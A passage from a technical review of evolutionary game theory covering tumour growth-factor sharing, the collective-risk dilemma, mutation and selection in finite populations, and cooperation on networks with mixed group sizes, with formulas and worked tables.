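*Share, but unequally* instead models cells that divide the good unequally, and the two types coexist only within a narrow range of added IGF-II. Cells cooperate when the medium contains none and compete when it contains plenty. Both models can explain coexistence that is lost when growth factor is added, so researchers cannot choose between them from that outcome alone. They would need to measure how much IGF-II reaches producers and non-producers at different distances. *Time of first contact determines cooperator success in a three-member microbial consortium* finds that distance also matters in simulations of a three-member community, where cooperators' success depends on how far apart they start and how quickly they grow towards each other.

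### From culture dishes to tumours

Archetti and colleagues suggest that this game could explain why some tumours return after treatment with drugs that remove growth factors. Growth slows at first, but producing is now more valuable, so the share of producers rises until the tumour has a new supply of growth factors. In 2015, The New York Times reported that the team was testing another approach, adding non-producers to mouse tumours in the hope that the tumours would collapse. The biologist Carlo Maley, who was not involved, found free riding among cancer cells plausible but noted that the experiment had used artificial mixtures and that nobody had yet documented cheating in real tumours.

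More recent work gives better evidence that cancer cells depend on a shared good. Guzelsoy, Elorza and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative nutrient scavenging is an evolutionary advantage in cancer*, grew several types of cancer cell with restricted nutrients. When the cells lacked an amino acid they needed, only the denser populations survived, according to a summary by Cancer Health. Sebens, Philipp and Adam (2025), in *Cancer cell cooperation*, describe the enzyme CNDP2, which frees amino acids from fragments of protein, as central to this cooperative scavenging. The result resembles the collapse of thin yeast cultures and suggests that the first few contributors achieve little. But a density threshold in a population of similar cells doesn't measure how much a single cell would gain by no longer making the enzyme, and that gain determines whether non-producers can spread.

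## The collective-risk dilemma: contributing to avoid a loss

Some public goods consist of avoiding a loss. Neighbours who raise a levee in time keep their houses, and countries that cut their emissions hope to keep their current climate. In 2008, Milinski and co-workers turned this situation into a laboratory game, the collective-risk dilemma, with climate change in mind. *Risk of collective failure provides an escape from the tragedy* (Santos and Pacheco, 2011) gave the game an evolutionary form, and many later models build on it.

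### A threshold good in disguise

Each member of a group of N starts with an endowment of 1. A cooperator gives up c of it, and a defector gives up nothing. If at least M members cooperate, everyone keeps what they have left. If fewer do, a disaster destroys all members' remaining endowments with probability r, the risk.

| Cooperating co-players | Defector earns | Cooperator earns | Gain from switching to cooperation |
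|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than M − 1 | 1 − r | 1 − r − c | −c |
| Exactly M − 1 | 1 − r | 1 − c | r − c |
| M or more | 1 | 1 − c | −c |

The last column is the gain sequence of the step good from the section on thresholds, with r in place of the benefit B. Escaping a total loss that would otherwise come with probability r is worth r to each player. The average gain is therefore

g(x) = r·p(x) − c

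where p(x) is again the pivotal probability. Cooperators increase only while it is above c/r, which Santos and Pacheco call the cost-to-risk ratio. Only this ratio affects the rest points. Giving up 10% of the endowment against a risk of 50% produces the same barrier and the same coexistence point as giving up 2% against a risk of 10%.

For thresholds between 2 and N − 1, p(x) peaks at x = (M − 1)/(N − 1), so cooperation can last only if c/r is below

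(N − 1 choose M − 1) · [(M − 1)/(N − 1)]^(M − 1) · [(N − M)/(N − 1)]^(N − M)

A player who expects exactly M − 1 others to contribute earns r − c more by joining them, so a rational player may well contribute in a single game if r is above c. Santos and Pacheco write that rational players would defect, because defectors earn more than cooperators in every mixed group. But, as in the linear game, that difference does not determine what a player should do.

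### Six players, three of whom must contribute

The standard example has N = 6, M = 3 and c = 0.1. The pivotal probability is 10x²(1 − x)³, which peaks at 0.3456 when 40% of the population cooperates. The risk must therefore exceed 0.1/0.3456 = 0.289 for cooperation to last.

This condition is demanding. If a group could appoint three contributors, the average cost per member would be 0.05, so the group would benefit at any risk above 0.05. A player who knew that exactly two others were contributing would join them at any risk above 0.1. Between 0.1 and 0.289, cooperation dies out only because players in randomly formed groups are pivotal too rarely.

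| Risk r | Barrier xL | Coexistence point xR | Groups that succeed at xR | Average payoff at xR | Average payoff if all defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | None | None | – | – | 0.80 |
| 0.3 | 0.342 | 0.460 | 58% | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.196 | 0.631 | 86% | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.146 | 0.699 | 93% | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.121 | 0.736 | 95% | 0.88 | 0 |

A higher risk lowers the barrier and raises the stable share of cooperators. Even when failure makes the loss certain, about one group in twenty fails at the coexistence point, because groups form at random and, with 26% defectors in the population, some groups of six contain four or more of them. These failures help sustain cooperation. If nearly every group were sure to succeed, a player's own contribution would rarely change the outcome, and cooperators would decline until failures became common enough again. Pacheco, Vasconcelos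 and Santos (2014), in *Climate change governance, cooperation and self-organization*, call the share of groups that succeed "group achievement" and use it to compare the model with experiments, which report the same quantity.

The risk r plays the same role as the benefit B in the gains, but if behaviour stays the same, a larger r makes everyone poorer, while a larger B never makes anyone poorer. As the risk rises from 0 to 0.289, nobody contributes in the long run and the average payoff falls from 1 to 0.71. Just above 0.289, a population that starts with enough cooperators earns about 0.80. Its payoff then rises with the risk and reaches 0.88 at r = 1, which is more than the 0.80 it earns at r = 0.2. A population that starts with 10% cooperators is below the barrier at every risk in the table, and it loses everything at r = 1.

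The height of the barrier depends on whether a cooperator's contribution is still deducted when disaster strikes. In the verbal description of the game, players lose whatever they have left in a disaster, so a cooperator and a defector should both end up with nothing. The payoff formula also deducts the contribution, which leaves the cooperator with −c. In the laboratory game, players can lose only what they have kept. Contributing to a group that fails then costs c(1 − r) on average instead of c, because with probability r the player would have lost the money anyway.

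With this correction, the barrier at r = 0.5 falls from 20% to 13%, while the coexistence point moves only from 63% to 64%. The lowest risk at which cooperation can last falls from 0.29 to 0.26. At r = 1, a failed contribution costs nothing, so the barrier disappears and the game becomes the step good with refunds. The model's predictions of how much cooperation a population can sustain are therefore more robust than its predictions of how hard cooperation is to start.

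### What a stricter target does

As with other step goods, a higher threshold M raises both the coexistence point and the barrier. The two rest points for groups of six, with r = 0.5 and c = 0.1, are as follows.

| Threshold M | Barrier | Coexistence point |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 46% |
| 3 | 20% | 63% |
| 4 | 37% | 80% |
| 5 | 54% | 95% |

If 30% of a population cooperates at first, cooperation grows to 63% with a threshold of three but dies out with a threshold of four.

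Santos and Pacheco nevertheless conclude that strict requirements, together with small groups and a high risk, make success more likely. In an infinite population, this is true only if the share of cooperators starts above the barrier. Their argument depends on finite populations, where random events can push the share past it. The extra cooperation also barely changes the average payoff, which is between 0.87 and 0.89 at the coexistence point for every threshold in the table, because the gains from more successful groups roughly offset the additional contributions.

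### Giving over several rounds

In the laboratory game, players contribute over ten rounds and can see what others have given so far. Hilbe, Abou Chakra and colleagues (2013) studied the effect of these repeated, visible contributions in *The Evolution of Strategic Timing in Collective-Risk Dilemmas*, starting with two players. The target equals one player's endowment, so a fair share is half of each player's endowment.

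If there is only one round and the risk r is below one half, giving the fair share costs more than the expected loss, and nobody gives. If r is above one half, fair sharers spread in a population of fair sharers and defectors only when they already make up more than (1 − r)/r of it. This fraction is 67% when r = 0.6 and 25% when r = 0.8.

With two rounds, players can give half their endowment in either round, in both or in neither, and can base the second decision on what the partner did in the first. This allows for a conditional cooperator, who waits and then gives only if the partner has already given. A player paired with a conditional cooperator can reach the target by giving half in the first round, but if the player waits until the second round to give, the partner gives nothing and the pair misses the target. Two conditional cooperators also miss it, since each waits for the other.

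Hilbe and colleagues followed the replicator equation from 20,000 random starting mixtures of strategies. At intermediate risks, early givers made up most of the population, because conditional cooperators were there to respond to them. At higher risks, giving moved to the second round, and when failure meant certain loss, second-round contributions were twice as common as first-round ones. Early contributions get cooperation started, but they largely disappear once most people cooperate, because giving late is then safer: someone who has already given can no longer threaten to withhold.

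A second round raised the average payoff most at moderate risks. Payoffs were lowest at an intermediate risk, as they are in the one-round model for populations that start above the barrier. In simulations, larger groups needed a higher risk before they contributed. Extra rounds partly offset this, but groups sometimes failed even with twelve rounds and a risk close to 1.

In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, Abou Chakra and Traulsen (2012) simulated the ten-round game with six players, each of whom could give 0, 1 or 2 units per round from an endowment of 20. The target was 60 units, half of the group's total endowment. Each strategy had a trigger level for every round and two possible contributions, one for when the common pot was above that level and one for when it was below. Players who gave one unit in every round were soon outcompeted. At high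 risk, the dominant pattern was to give nothing for five rounds and then two units in each of the last five.

Waiting works because it raises the threshold to M = N, turning a game in which some players could free ride into one in which everyone must contribute. If the pot is empty after five rounds, the group can reach 60 units only if all six members give the maximum in every remaining round. However, a single mistake is then enough for the group to fail.

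When the common pot earned enough interest, players contributed in the first half of the game, because a small early payment could replace a larger late one. Cooperation was harder when the exact target was uncertain. At a level of risk where groups reached a known target 95% of the time, slight uncertainty about the target cut the success rate to 80%, and greater uncertainty cut it to 50%.

### When the loss can come at any time

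In both of these models disaster can strike only after the last round. Abou Chakra, Bumann and colleagues (2018), in *Immediate action is the best strategy when facing uncertain climate change*, let it strike earlier or more than once. In each round in which a loss is possible, every player loses a fraction α of their remaining wealth with a probability that falls as the total in the common pot grows. For a player with initial wealth W who gives c1 and then c2 over two rounds, the expected payoff is

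(1 − α·p(C2)) · [(1 − α·p(C1)) · (W − c1) − c2]

where C1 and C2 are the group's total contributions after each round and p(C) is the probability of a loss.

An invented example shows how timing matters. Two players each own 1, and a loss takes half of their wealth (α = 0.5). The probability of a loss falls linearly from 1 when the pot is empty to 0 when it holds everything they own. Each player gives 0.4 in total, on the same schedule as the other.

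| When each player gives 0.4 | Payoff if a loss can strike in both rounds | Payoff if a loss can strike only in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| All in the first round | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Half in each round | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| All in the second round | 0.07 | 0.42 |

When losses can recur, an early contribution lowers the risk twice. In this example, players who give nothing end up with 0.25, which is less than they would get by giving early but more than they would get under either of the two slower schedules. If the only possible loss comes at the end, the payoff depends on the total contributed and not on the schedule, so players may wait for strategic reasons.

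Abou Chakra and colleagues simulated the evolution of contributions for four kinds of risk curve, with losses possible in every round, only the first, only the last, or one random round. Waiting to contribute was the winning strategy only when the loss could come only in the last round and the risk dropped sharply at a threshold. In most other cases, players gave a substantial amount in the first round. Moderate losses were also enough to produce contributions if they could happen repeatedly and contributing noticeably lowered the risk.

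The title of their paper is broader than this result. Most of the simulations paired players in a population of 100, though groups of eight behaved similarly, and the advantage of acting early assumes that the risk depends on what has been contributed so far. People do seem to react to uncertain timing. *Timing Uncertainty in Collective Risk Dilemmas Encourages Group Reciprocation and Polarization* (Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues, 2020) reports more early generosity, but also more polarised outcomes, in an experiment with an uncertain deadline.

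Abou Chakra and colleagues also solved a one-round game between a rich and a poor player in which the risk of loss falls linearly with the total contributed. If the rich player owns more than twice as much as the poor player, the rich player gives half of their wealth and the poor player gives nothing. For example, if they own 4 units and 1 unit, the rich player gives 2, which lowers the risk for both to 60%.

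This changes if the rich player is easier to protect. Suppose the risk to the rich player vanishes once the pot holds 0.5 units, a tenth of the total wealth, while the risk to the poor player falls as before. The poor player now gives 0.5 units, half of their wealth. This makes the rich player safe without giving anything, while the poor player still faces a 90% risk. Unequal exposure to risk can thus shift the burden back to the poor player, even where unequal wealth alone would place it on the rich one.

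### Players who respond to the risk

Players can also base their decisions on the size of the risk. *Evolution of conditional cooperation in collective-risk social dilemma with repeated group interactions* (Hua, Hui and Liu, 2023) models groups of six with a threshold of three that play for five rounds on average. Conditional cooperators defect at first and pay an observation cost to learn the risk and the number of cooperators. From a set round onwards, they contribute if the risk is at least as high as their tolerance level and the group is short of contributors. By contrast, the conditional cooperators of Hilbe and colleagues contribute only when others have done so.

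Hua and colleagues report that this strategy promotes cooperation, especially when the risk is low. In a population of only cooperators and conditional cooperators, the two strategies did coexist at a risk of 0.25, where the one-round model predicts full defection. But the tolerance level in that case was 0.5, so the conditional cooperators never switched. They defected in every round and still bore an observation cost of 0.3 for information they did not use. This cost explains the cooperators' success. Spread over five rounds, it is 0.06 per round, which reduces a cooperator's disadvantage from 0.10 to 0.04 and the lowest risk that sustains cooperation from 0.29 to 0.12.

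When the population also included ordinary defectors, who pay nothing to observe, cooperation again failed to emerge at low risk. Conditional behaviour made a difference when the risk was above the tolerance level. At a risk of 0.5 and a tolerance of 0.2, all three strategies could coexist if the conditional cooperators stepped in from the second round. The later they stepped in, the fewer starting mixtures led to coexistence, and none did if they waited until the fifth round. Stepping in early therefore gives cooperation another way to persist, but full defection remained stable throughout, so populations that start close to it still end there.

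Zhou, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary dynamics of collective-risk social dilemma game with risk uncertainty*, use the same group size, threshold and cost, but draw the risk of each game at random between 0 and 1. Only the average risk affects the expected payoffs of players who always cooperate or always defect, so with just these two strategies, a very large population would have the same rest points as at r = 0.5. Adaptive players pay to learn the actual risk and contribute if it is above their tolerance. Cooperation was higher than in a population without adaptive players when their tolerance was 0.2, and lower when it was 0.6 or 0.8.

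In a population of 60 that started with equal numbers of the three types, adaptive players were most likely to take over when their tolerance was about 0.5, even though a population made up entirely of adaptive players would earn more at a lower tolerance. Ignoring the cost of observing, such a population with tolerance t would earn 0.9 + 0.1t − t²/2 on average. This average peaks at 0.905 when t = 0.1, where a player contributes whenever the expected loss exceeds the contribution. At a tolerance of 0.5 it is only 0.825, because everyone defects in half of the games, including many in which the group would have done better to contribute.

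## Chance, mistakes and small populations

The replicator equation describes an infinitely large population, in which chance averages out. Such a population can never cross a coordination barrier if it starts below it. In a population of fifty, a few lucky or mistaken choices change the share of cooperators by several percentage points, so the population can drift across the barrier in either direction.

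### Imitation with errors

Suppose a population has Z members, k of whom cooperate. At each step, one randomly chosen member compares payoffs with another and copies that member's strategy with probability

1/(1 + e^(−β·(payoff of the other − own payoff)))

This is the Fermi rule, which comes from statistical physics, and β is the selection strength. At β = 0, payoffs have no effect, and the member copies with probability 0.5. At β = 5, a member copies someone who earns 0.1 more with probability 0.62, and someone who earns 0.1 less with probability 0.38.

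Let Δ(k) be the average payoff of cooperators minus that of defectors when k members cooperate. The number of cooperators is e^(βΔ(k)) times as likely to rise by one as to fall by one. The direction of selection still depends only on the sign of Δ(k), but the number of cooperators can also move against selection at any step.

Without mutation, the population always ends up with only cooperators or only defectors. These are absorbing states, which it cannot leave. A coexistence point can only delay this end, though sometimes for an extremely long time. The useful quantity is therefore the fixation probability, the chance that a single mutant's strategy eventually takes over. For a cooperator among defectors it is

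ρC = 1/(1 + the sum over i from 1 to Z − 1 of e^(−β(Δ(1) + ... + Δ(i))))

If payoffs make no difference, every term in the sum is 1 and ρC is 1/Z. *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations* compares mutants with this neutral value, and shows that a single cooperator who reciprocates can beat it in a population of defectors, even though defection is evolutionarily stable. The corresponding probability for a single defector among cooperators, ρD, satisfies

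ρC/ρD = e^(β(Δ(1) + ... + Δ(Z − 1)))

With mutation, a member sometimes changes strategy regardless of payoffs, so no state is absorbing. In the long run, the population spends a fixed share of its time at each number of cooperators, wherever it started. These shares form the stationary distribution. If mutations are so rare that each mutant dies out or takes over before the next appears, the population is almost always uniform. Hauert and McAvoy show that it then spends a share ρC/(ρC + ρD) of its time with only cooperators.

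### Why small populations favour defectors

In a finite population, members compare themselves with people who may have been in their own group. Take any cooperator and any defector. They share a group with probability q = (N − 1)/(Z − 1), and then both receive the same benefit while the defector is ahead by c. If they are not in the same group, they draw their co-players from the same Z − 2 people, so the cooperator's average lead is the average gain from switching. Together,

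Δ(k) = (1 − q)·(average gain from switching) − q·c

In a very large population, q is close to zero and the second term disappears. In the linear game, the gain is c(F/N − 1) whatever the others do, so cooperators earn more only if

F > N/(1 − (N − 1)/(Z − 1))

| Population, with groups of ten | Smallest F at which cooperators do as well as defectors |
|---|---|
| 10 | None |
| 20 | 19 |
| 55 | 12 |
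| 100 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 10.1 |

With F = 12, selection thus favours defectors in populations smaller than 55 and cooperators in larger ones. At 55 neither has an advantage, and k cooperators take over with probability k/55. Pacheco and colleagues trace this effect, another case of spite, to W. D. Hamilton, who described it in 1970.

A threshold makes population size matter more. Pacheco and colleagues calculated how population size, Z, affects their stag hunt, in which the linear return starts only once M members contribute. Their example has a group size of N = 10 and a threshold of M = 5, with F either 12, above the group size, or 8, below it. The numbers below, calculated from their payoffs, show where cooperators earn more than defectors.

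| Population | F = 12 | F = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Never | Never |
| 15 | Only with 7 cooperators | Never |
| 20 | 8 to 11 cooperators | Never |
| 25 | 9 to 16 | Only with 12 cooperators |
| 40 | 13 to 29 | 16 to 23 |
| Infinite | Above 28% | 35% to 71% |

With F = 8, the two interior rest points appear together at Z = 25 and then move apart. With F = 12, they appear together at Z = 15, but the upper one later disappears. Pacheco and colleagues write that it has gone by Z = 40. By their formulas, it is still present at that size, between 29 and 30 cooperators, although defectors' payoff lead above it is never more than 8% of the cost of contributing. It vanishes only at Z = 55, the turning point of the linear game, because a population with a single defector has no group below the threshold and its members are in effect playing the linear game.

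### When selection favours a single cooperator

If selection is weak, the formula for ρC simplifies to

ρC ≈ 1/Z + (β/Z²)·(sum over k of (Z − k)·Δ(k))

The payoff difference with few cooperators counts most, because a mutant's strategy has to get through small numbers before it can reach large ones, and it usually dies out on the way. In a large population, the sum becomes an average of the gain function g(x) weighted by 1 − x. Each gain dj then receives the weight (N − j)/(N(N + 1)), and ρC exceeds 1/Z if

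N·d0 + (N − 1)·d1 + ... + 1·d(N − 1) > 0

Gokhale and Traulsen give the same condition in terms of the payoffs of the two strategies. *Fixation in large populations* (2014) also credits Kurokawa and Ihara, who published it in 2009.

For two players the test is 2·d0 + d1 > 0. In a stag hunt, this means the barrier must lie below one third, a condition that *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008) calls the 1/3-rule. The stag hunt with gains of −1 and +2 has its barrier at exactly one third. The rule also holds for Hauert and McAvoy's public good with economies of scale, where the gain grows in equal steps, but not for group games in general.

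For a step good, whose only positive gain is d(M − 1), the test becomes

c/B < 2(N − M + 1)/(N(N + 1))

In groups of five, the limits are as follows.

| Threshold M | Cooperation can last in an infinite population if c/B is below | Selection favours a single cooperator if c/B is below |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.267 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.133 |

The standard example with M = 3 and c/B = 0.2 is exactly neutral. At c/B = 0.25 the good fails the test even though the barrier is at 29%, below one third. The barrier's position alone does not determine the result here, because g depends on x in a more complicated way than in a two-player game.

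Gokhale and Traulsen also compare the two fixation probabilities. In a large population, ρC exceeds ρD if the gains add up to more than zero, which for a step good means c/B < 1/N, whatever the threshold. This comparison can give a different result from comparing each strategy with a neutral mutant. With M = 2 and c/B = 0.25, a single cooperator and a single defector are both more likely to take over than a neutral mutant, but the defector is the more likely of the two. With M = 4 and c/B = 0.17, both are less likely to take over than a neutral mutant.

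The test for a single cooperator applies only when selection is weak relative to population size. *Multiplayer social dilemmas in completely mixed populations and networks of mixing communities* takes the limit in which selection strength times population size goes to zero, and notes that the result can depend on how these two quantities are related. Under strong selection, a lone cooperator has almost no chance in a step good with M of two or more, even if the good passes the test, because the first cooperators earn less than defectors and so are rarely copied. In *Extrapolating Weak Selection in Evolutionary Games*, Wu and colleagues (2013) conclude more generally that a ranking of two strategies under weak selection need not hold under stronger selection when there are more than two players.

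### Crossing the barrier by mistake

Fixation probabilities describe a population in which mutants appear one at a time. Santos and Pacheco studied the collective-risk dilemma with more frequent mistakes, in a population of 50 playing the standard six-player game with a threshold of three. They set the selection strength to 5 and the mutation rate to 0.01, so one decision in a hundred ignores payoffs.

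At high risk, this population spends most of its time with cooperators in the majority, whatever its initial share of cooperators. Mistakes and chance take it over the barrier, and selection then carries it to the coexistence point and keeps it nearby. Santos and Pacheco call this tunnelling and say it makes the barrier irrelevant.

Calculations with their transition probabilities confirm the result for their settings and show how much it depends on those settings. In this small population, at a risk of 0.5, the barrier is between 11 and 12 cooperators and the coexistence point is between 30 and 31. Fifty steps correspond to one decision per member.

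| Risk r | Selection strength β | Mutation rate | Time spent above the barrier | Decisions per member to get from no cooperators to the coexistence point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.01 | Nearly all | About 60 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.01 | 90% | About 170 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.001 | 20% | About 5,000 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 0.01 | Over 99% | About 47,000 |

The finding is robust when the risk is 1, but when the risk is 0.5, a tenfold drop in the mutation rate turns a mostly cooperative population into a mostly defecting one.

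Part of the cooperation in the second row comes from mutation rather than from risk. If payoffs had no effect, a population of 50 with a mutation rate of 0.01 would spend almost equal time at every number of cooperators. It would therefore be above the same barrier 76% of the time, and selection raises that to 90%.

If mutations become rarer still, the share of time spent cooperating depends only on the fixation probabilities. For the collective-risk dilemma with these numbers,

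ρC/ρD = e^(5·(44r/6 − 4.9))

which is above 1 only if the risk exceeds 0.67. At a risk of 0.5 the population would be all defectors 99.8% of the time, at 0.75 it would be all cooperators 95% of the time, and at 1 almost always. The threshold M does not appear in this formula. A stricter target therefore does nothing to make cooperation more common when mistakes are very rare, although Santos and Pacheco count strict targets among the conditions for success.

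The coexistence point explains why the mutation rate matters so much at a risk of 0.5. When mistakes are common, they keep both types present, and the population can stay near 60% cooperators for a long time. When mistakes are rare enough, the population drifts to all cooperators or all defectors before the next mistake, and the all-defector state is much harder to leave. Hauert and McAvoy use 1/Z² as the benchmark for rare mutations when chance dominates, or 0.0004 for a population of Z = 50. Under strong selection, they find that populations with a coexistence point remain mixed even below that rate, because fixation takes an extremely long time.

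In the table, raising the selection strength β from 5 to 20 increases the share of time spent cooperating from 90% to over 99%, but makes the first crossing about 270 times slower. Below the barrier, stronger selection makes members less likely to copy cooperators, so the population relies more on mistakes to reach the barrier. A stationary distribution doesn't show how long the first crossing takes. If 50 countries each reconsidered their policy once a year, it would take about 60 years in the most favourable row and 47,000 in the least favourable. Until then, the outcome would depend on the starting point.

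### What economists found for the classic stag hunt

Economists had studied the same problem in the 1990s, mostly assuming that mistakes were very rare. In Young's *The Evolution of Conventions* (1993), players choose a best reply to an incomplete record of past play and occasionally make a mistake. When mistakes are very unlikely, the players typically stay at the same coordination outcome almost all the time. Kandori, Mailath and Rob showed in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (1993) that, in symmetric two-player games with two strategies, this is the risk-dominant outcome, where each player makes the choice that gives the higher payoff if the partner is equally likely to do either thing.

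Suppose the barrier between full defection and full cooperation is at two thirds cooperators in a population of 60. Leaving full defection then takes about 40 mistakes close together, while leaving full cooperation takes about 20. As mistakes become rarer, 40 together become much less likely than 20, so the population spends almost all its time defecting.

Pacheco and colleagues summarise these results by saying that in the classic stag hunt the population almost always stays at the non-cooperative outcome. This is true when hunting alone is the safer choice, as in the usual version of the story. When the barrier is below one half, cooperation is risk-dominant, and the same theory predicts that a population with rare mistakes will mostly cooperate. The earlier stag hunt with gains of −1 and +2 is an example, since its barrier is at one third.

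The economists' results are therefore compatible with those of Santos and Pacheco. At a risk of 0.5, the collective-risk dilemma also predicts defection in the limit of rare mistakes, and the cooperation in the stationary distribution depends on a mistake rate of 1%. The realistic rate has to be measured, and it probably differs between bacteria and governments.

Economists also question how reliable such predictions are. According to *Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008), Ellison noted in 1993 that the time random errors need to cause a switch can be "incredibly long", though it can be shorter when the population moves through a series of nearby stable states. The paper also cites a 1996 result by Bergin and Lipman that, with suitably chosen mistake probabilities, any stable state of the error-free process can be the one the population occupies in the long run. A prediction that cooperation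 prevails therefore depends partly on assumptions about when people make mistakes, and is more likely to hold if defectors experiment more than cooperators.

### The case for many small agreements

Santos and Pacheco use the same population of 50 to compare groups of 4, 8, 12, 24 and 48, with a cost-to-risk ratio of 0.1. In one version the threshold is always two cooperators, and in the other it is half the group. In both versions, cooperation is most common in the smallest groups. As in infinite populations, smaller groups have a lower barrier if the threshold is half the group and a higher one if it stays at two.

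They conclude that many agreements among a few parties, each addressing a high-risk regional problem with a strict target, may do more for the climate than world summits that try to include everyone.

The fixation probabilities support the direction of this result. When mistakes are very rare, cooperation prevails if c/r is below (Z − N)/(N(Z − 1)), a threshold that approaches 1/N as the population becomes very large.

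| Group size | Limit on c/r in a population of 50 | Limit on c/r in a very large population |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.235 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.107 | 0.125 |
| 12 | 0.065 | 0.083 |
| 24 | 0.022 | 0.042 |
| 48 | 0.0009 | 0.021 |

At a ratio of 0.1, only groups of four and eight pass in either column. For the largest groups, most of the disadvantage in the first column comes from the small population. With groups of 48 in a population of 50, any two players share a group 96% of the time, and defectors earn more than cooperators at every mix of the two, even if each cooperator's contribution were certain to decide the outcome. In a very large population, groups of 48 could sustain cooperation at the same ratio with either threshold, if enough players cooperated at the start.

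How far this applies to a world summit depends on how governments make decisions. The small-population effect arises because members copy whoever earns more, even someone in their own group who is ahead only because they saved the cost of contributing. If a government instead compared its own country's payoffs from contributing and not contributing, being in one group with every other country would not count against cooperation. The other argument for small groups, that each contribution is more likely to decide the outcome, applies in both cases.

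The model also gives each group its own target and its own disaster. This describes a regional agreement on a shared river or fishery well, but not a climate agreement among six countries, which can meet their target and still suffer the losses if the rest of the world misses its own.

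## Networks, unequal group sizes and relatedness

The binomial formula used to calculate the barrier and the coexistence point assumes that all groups are the same size and that co-players are a random sample of the population. Real groups seldom meet either condition. People work with their neighbours, relatives live together, and some people belong to far more groups than others. Violating these assumptions can move the two rest points in either direction.

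### Games of two sizes

Even if players still meet at random, they may play in groups of different sizes. In *Emergence of cooperation in nonlinear higher-order public goods games*, a fraction θ of games have three players and the rest have two. Each size has its own synergy factor, w2 for pairs and w3 for three-player games. The average gain from switching is then

g(x) = (1 − θ)·[(b/2)(1 − x + w2·x) − c] + θ·[(b/3)(1 − x + w3·x)² − c]

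g only rises if both games are synergistic and only falls if both are discounting. In either case, mixing group sizes only moves the single interior rest point. If one game is synergistic and the other discounting, g can fall and then rise, which allows two interior rest points. Cooperators can invade a population of defectors if b/c is above 6/(3 − θ), and full cooperation is stable if b/c is above 6/[3w2(1 − θ) + 2w3²θ].

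The two conditions produce five regimes, all of which appear when one game in ten has three players and pairs have strong discounting (w2 = 0.5).

| Synergy in three-player games | b/c = 2.0 | b/c = 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| w3 = 1.5 | All defect | 15% cooperate |
| w3 = 2.7 | All defect | All cooperate if x starts above 77%, otherwise 39% cooperate |
| w3 = 3 | All cooperate if x starts above 84%, otherwise all defect | All cooperate |

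In the middle row, at b/c = 2.2, pair games alone would lead to coexistence with 18% cooperators. Three-player games alone would lead to full cooperation if the share of cooperators starts above 10%, and to full defection if it starts below. When the two are combined, the population no longer ends in full defection and the stable share of cooperators doubles, but a population that starts with few cooperators does not reach full cooperation.

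In earlier simulations of the prisoner's dilemma, adding enough three-player games caused an abrupt change to bistability. *Directed percolation in higher-order social dilemmas* (2026) tests whether group games also create a new kind of behaviour near the point where a strategy dies out. Its simulations show the same large-scale patterns there as in pairwise games. Group games can therefore change when cooperation appears, and how suddenly, without changing the statistics of how it dies out.

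### Players who belong to many groups

On a network, each player and their neighbours can form a group. A player with six neighbours then takes part in seven games, one centred on the player and one on each neighbour. In a scale-free network, most players have few neighbours and a small number, called hubs, have very many.

Santos and Pacheco studied the collective-risk dilemma on scale-free networks of 500 players. The average group had seven members, the smallest had four, and every group needed three cooperators. Compared with a well-mixed population in groups of seven, the coexistence point was clearly higher when the risk was high, and the barrier was slightly lower.

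This happens because a fixed threshold affects groups of different sizes differently. The rest points below are for well-mixed populations with a threshold of three and a cost-to-risk ratio of 0.2.

| Group size | Barrier | Coexistence point |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 31% | 92% |
| 7 | 17% | 54% |
| 20 | 6% | 17% |

A scale-free network combines the low barrier of large groups with the high coexistence point of small ones. A cooperator on a hub earns payoffs from many games, including one in a large group centred on the hub, which easily reaches the required three contributors. Members of small groups copy the hub, which helps their own groups reach the target. Most groups are small, so they determine where the population settles. When Santos and Pacheco made the threshold proportional to group size, the advantage shrank because cooperation was no longer easy to start in large groups.

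Their calculation assumes that cooperators are placed at random and that players can copy anyone in the population, so it leaves out the clusters that form when people copy their neighbours and doesn't show how often cooperators end up on hubs. *Emergence of cooperation in nonlinear higher-order public goods games* simulates how cooperation spreads among 2,400 players who copy members of their own groups in a mixture of two- and three-player games. Cooperation spread at a lower benefit on scale-free networks than in a well-mixed population. With 5% cooperators at the start, it spread most easily when they occupied the hubs. When they occupied the least connected positions, full cooperation required a higher benefit than in a well-mixed population.

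Hubs therefore spread whichever strategy does well on them, and cooperation benefits only if it reaches them early. Both models add up payoffs over all games, so a hub can look successful partly because it plays more often. If players compared average payoffs per game, hubs would probably have less influence.

### Networks without hubs

When all players belong to the same number of groups and all groups are the same size, the result depends on whom players copy. Simulations of mixed games on such networks closely matched the well-mixed predictions. The paper attributes this to its copying rule, in which a player compares payoffs with one member of one group.

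Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A unified framework for imitation dynamics on higher-order networks*, show how much this choice matters. In their model, a player consults q members in each of s groups and copies one of them, favouring those with higher payoffs. In the linear game, where every player belongs to k groups of N members, selection favours cooperation over defection if

F > (N/k)·(k − 1 + 1/η)

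Here η depends on the network and on how widely players consult. If they consult members of only one group, η is 1 and F must exceed N, as in a large well-mixed population. For groups of five with four groups per player, the value F must exceed falls from 5 to 4.13 if players consult two members in each of two groups, and to 3.82 if they consult one member in each. Consulting different groups helps because comparing payoffs within a single group mostly shows that its defectors earn more.

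Lin and colleagues prove that this ranking of copying rules holds for every multiplayer social dilemma, including threshold games. But they compare fixation probabilities under weak selection, which does not show where the barrier and the coexistence point are.

The advantage of a network also fades as players join more groups. *Hyperedge approximation for stochastic processes on higher-order networks* (2026) finds that, as this happens, the critical b/c for a synergistic or discounted good approaches 6/(w + 2) for pairs and 18/(w² + 2w + 3) for groups of three. These limits are the same as the thresholds in the previous section for a single cooperator in a large well-mixed population. The paper concludes that larger groups face a stronger dilemma, but by these formulas groups of three have the lower critical b/c when w is above about 2.3.

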